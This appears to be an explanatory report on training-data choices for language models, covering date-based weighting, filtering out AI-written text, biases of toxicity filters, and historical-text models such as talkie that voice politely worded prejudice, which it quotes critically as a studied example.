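Few developers would train on a single year of text, so Thomas and colleagues also compared two more realistic choices. They trained some models on all the FineWeb text up to a cut-off year and others on only the last five years of it, then tested both on text from the following year.

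The models trained on recent text usually did better on web pages and biomedical papers, but showed no clear advantage on preprints in fields such as physics and computing. Recent text also helped in later stages of training. When the researchers continued training the models on scientific papers, five-year-old papers always worked less well than current ones. When they fine-tuned a model to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using only the latest year's examples raised its accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

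Thomas and colleagues recommend that developers sample text less often as it ages but keep some from every period. This is roughly the opposite of weighting old text more heavily for its tone. They did not measure tone, so a developer could still use more old text for better manners and accept slightly worse predictions. However, researchers have measured only the loss from using older text, not the gain in manners.

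### Old text as a way to avoid AI writing

Date is more useful than tone to a developer who wants to avoid AI writing, because people wrote almost everything in crawls from before ChatGPT's release. Selecting text by crawl date doesn't require an accurate AI detector, and nobody can add AI text to those crawls now.

A strict cut-off would also remove much human writing, along with all knowledge of later events. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI in a little over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. At that rate, the developer would discard nearly two human pages for every AI page. A detector would keep more human pages, but it would sometimes be wrong.

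Either method would probably make the corpus less cheerful, because AI-written websites are so positive. Neither would remove the insults that people write, so making a model polite is a separate aim.

### The costs of filtering by tone

A developer could ignore dates and remove hostile text from every year. The result then depends on how well the filter recognises hostility.

Some filters are simple lists of banned words. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained any word on a list of obscene terms (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024, *Toxicity of the Commons*). But in one collection of old newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

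Research from 2021 found that blocking pornographic material removed text about LGBTQ people and text in African American English. Such a filter may therefore do the most harm to the people it was partly meant to protect.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters (two word lists and two trained classifiers) on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The table shows, for each group, the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each filter flagged.

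| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words, used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the extra flags for women and transgender people came from the list of sexual words. The slur list flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people. This is evidence against the list of sexual words, but much weaker evidence against filtering in general.

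The percentages are also much higher than they would be for ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues describe the sample as sentences that at least one filter had flagged, but the four rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%, so the sample must include some sentences that no filter flagged at the reported settings. Pornographic sites often mention women and transgender people, so some of the difference may come from sexual content that the list was designed to catch. Researchers would need a random sample of all sentences about each group to find out how much harmless text the filters remove.

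Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. For example, automated systems had flagged a sentence that praised a story's characters, including an African-American drag queen.

The true error rate is probably lower than 88.5%, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. They saw arguments for and against keeping some text, such as advertisements for sex work, which could demean sex workers but also make them visible.

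The filters missed harmful text as well. All four let through 2,948 sentences that a separate program, designed to check chatbot messages, flagged for toxicity or demeaning portrayals. A filtered corpus could therefore lose friendly mentions of a minority while keeping hostile ones.

### Why old text can be polite and hateful

Choosing text that is both old and polite would not solve this problem. Newspaper editors and book publishers used to keep most swearing and abuse out of print, but many of them printed racist and sexist claims in calm language.

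In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they trained only on English text from before 1931. To turn it into a chatbot, they fine-tuned it partly on etiquette manuals and guides to letter writing. They warn that its answers can be offensive because it reflects the values of its training text.

Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It refused, claiming that the association would harm the child, and added that "Black and white should be kept separate." The answer contains no insult or swear word, so a tool that screens for rudeness could easily miss it.

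Arnett and colleagues designed a scale that keeps prejudice separate from aggression. It runs from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the text does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions a stereotype or violence objectively |
| 1 | Implies a prejudice without stating it |
| 2 | States a prejudice clearly but not aggressively |
| 3 | Promotes hatred, violence or one group's superiority |

Talkie's answer would score at least 2.

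The researchers had a language model rate about 2 million passages, mostly from old books and newspapers, for violence and for prejudice about race, gender, religion and disability. Generally, fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0 for any one type of prejudice. These rates are rough because the researchers had only 15 human-labelled passages to check the ratings against. Even if the rates are right, a large library would still contain a lot of prejudiced text.

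Toxicity classifiers built for the web are a poor substitute for this scale. The one that Arnett and colleagues tried on old text tended to give high scores to passages with many capital letters, and it gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". A developer who used it to choose the mildest old text might discard military history and keep polite arguments for segregation.

### Models trained only on historical text

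Talkie and similar models are an extreme case of weighting by date because they are trained on no web text, so they show what a developer would give up by excluding it.

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing on web text from FineWeb. Talkie scored lower on average than its twin on standard tests. About half of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that someone in 1930 could not have answered.

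Scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. Computers often misread letters when they convert images of old pages into text. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary scanned text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

The test may also favour modern text. Luo and colleagues gave several models HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a description. They then selected questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote them in the style of the 1800s.

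| Model | Parameters | Latest training text | Original test | Rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 65.9% | 54.0% |

The modern models did worse when the language of the questions changed, while TypewriterLM did better, so part of its weakness on the original test came from unfamiliar language. But Qwen3-4B still did best on the rewritten questions, even though it is smaller than either historical model. It was also trained on far more text than historical models can be. TypewriterLM's corpus has only 54 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion, but Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion.

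#### Does old training text make a model write as people used to?

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. They wrote 866 questions, with answers drawn mostly from 187 texts of the time. One question asks what an Indian historian would have written in 1922 about a British official's role in Indian education.

The researchers ran the test in two ways. They first measured how much probability each model gave to the authentic answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best, giving the authentic answer the highest probability on 39.5% of questions with a missing phrase or sentence, compared with 18.2% for a version trained on web text.

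They then let the models write their own answers, and the ranking changed:

| Model | Writing in the style and viewpoint of the period | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chatbot version | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Scores are out of 100, but an authentic text would average only about 90 in the first column. Another language model judged the answers. Even the best modern models tended to exaggerate the period style, for example by adding "thee" and "thou" to novels where nobody would have spoken that way.

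Chronologic measures how well answers fit their period, not how polite or prejudiced they are. But it suggests that a model trained only on old text writes in old ways by default, which would include the period's common prejudices. A capable modern model can write in an old style when asked, so a developer who wants old-fashioned courtesy could ask for it, or teach it in post-training, without making the opinions of 1910 the default.

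Historical models also reflect a narrow group of people. Polay and colleagues argue that talkie's training text probably overrepresents white, male and elite writers, because much of what other people wrote was never printed or has not been digitised. In the Polish collection, one library supplied almost 79% of the text. Giving such text more weight would also give more influence to those writers and to that library's choices.

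### Checks a developer could run

A developer who still thinks older text might help could test the idea before changing a large model's training mixture. The test should use the text that remains after extraction and filtering, because those steps remove many comments.

#### Label a sample from each period

People should label random passages from each period, with separate labels for rudeness and prejudice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6% and 8%, they would need about 2,500 passages per period.

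Even a good classifier isn't enough on its own. Johansen and colleagues cite research that found models with precision above 90% or 95% can still introduce enough bias to reverse the direction of a result. A developer who relied on such a classifier could end up giving more weight to the ruder period.

#### Compare the same sources

The developer should also compare the same websites in both periods, to rule out a change caused only by a different mix of sites. For example, if 10% of forum text and 2% of article text is toxic in both periods, the toxic share of the corpus rises from 6% to 8% when forums grow from half of the text to three quarters.

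If newer text is ruder because more of it comes from forums, it would be simpler to reduce the weight of forums directly than to give old text more weight, which would also reduce the weight of recent articles. Weighting by date makes more sense if the same sites became ruder and the developer can't find milder sources on the same subjects.

#### Train small models on different mixtures

Finally, the developer could train several small models that differ only in their mixture:

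- The current mixture
- The same mixture with double the weight on old text
- The current dates, but with more weight on milder sources
- The current mixture without pages that a detector identifies as AI writing

Each model should be trained on the same number of tokens and given the same post-training. The developer should train at least two models on each mixture to see how much the results vary by chance.

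This need not be expensive. *Wieszcz-XIX* trained a model with 349 million parameters on about 13 billion tokens for roughly $67, using one rented graphics card. At that price, training two models for each of the four mixtures would cost about $540, not including post-training and tests.

The tests should check whether each model produces rude replies or politely worded prejudice, and whether it can recognise both. They should also measure how well each model predicts text by and about minorities, in case training on a milder mixture of text has made it worse at this.

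The text used to test models needs to be recent. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all past text with models trained on only the last five years. When they chose between them using the latest available year, they picked the one that did better the following year 97% of the time. When they used five-year-old web text, they picked correctly only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

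The best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Repeating the comparison at two or three sizes would show whether the differences grow or shrink as models get larger.
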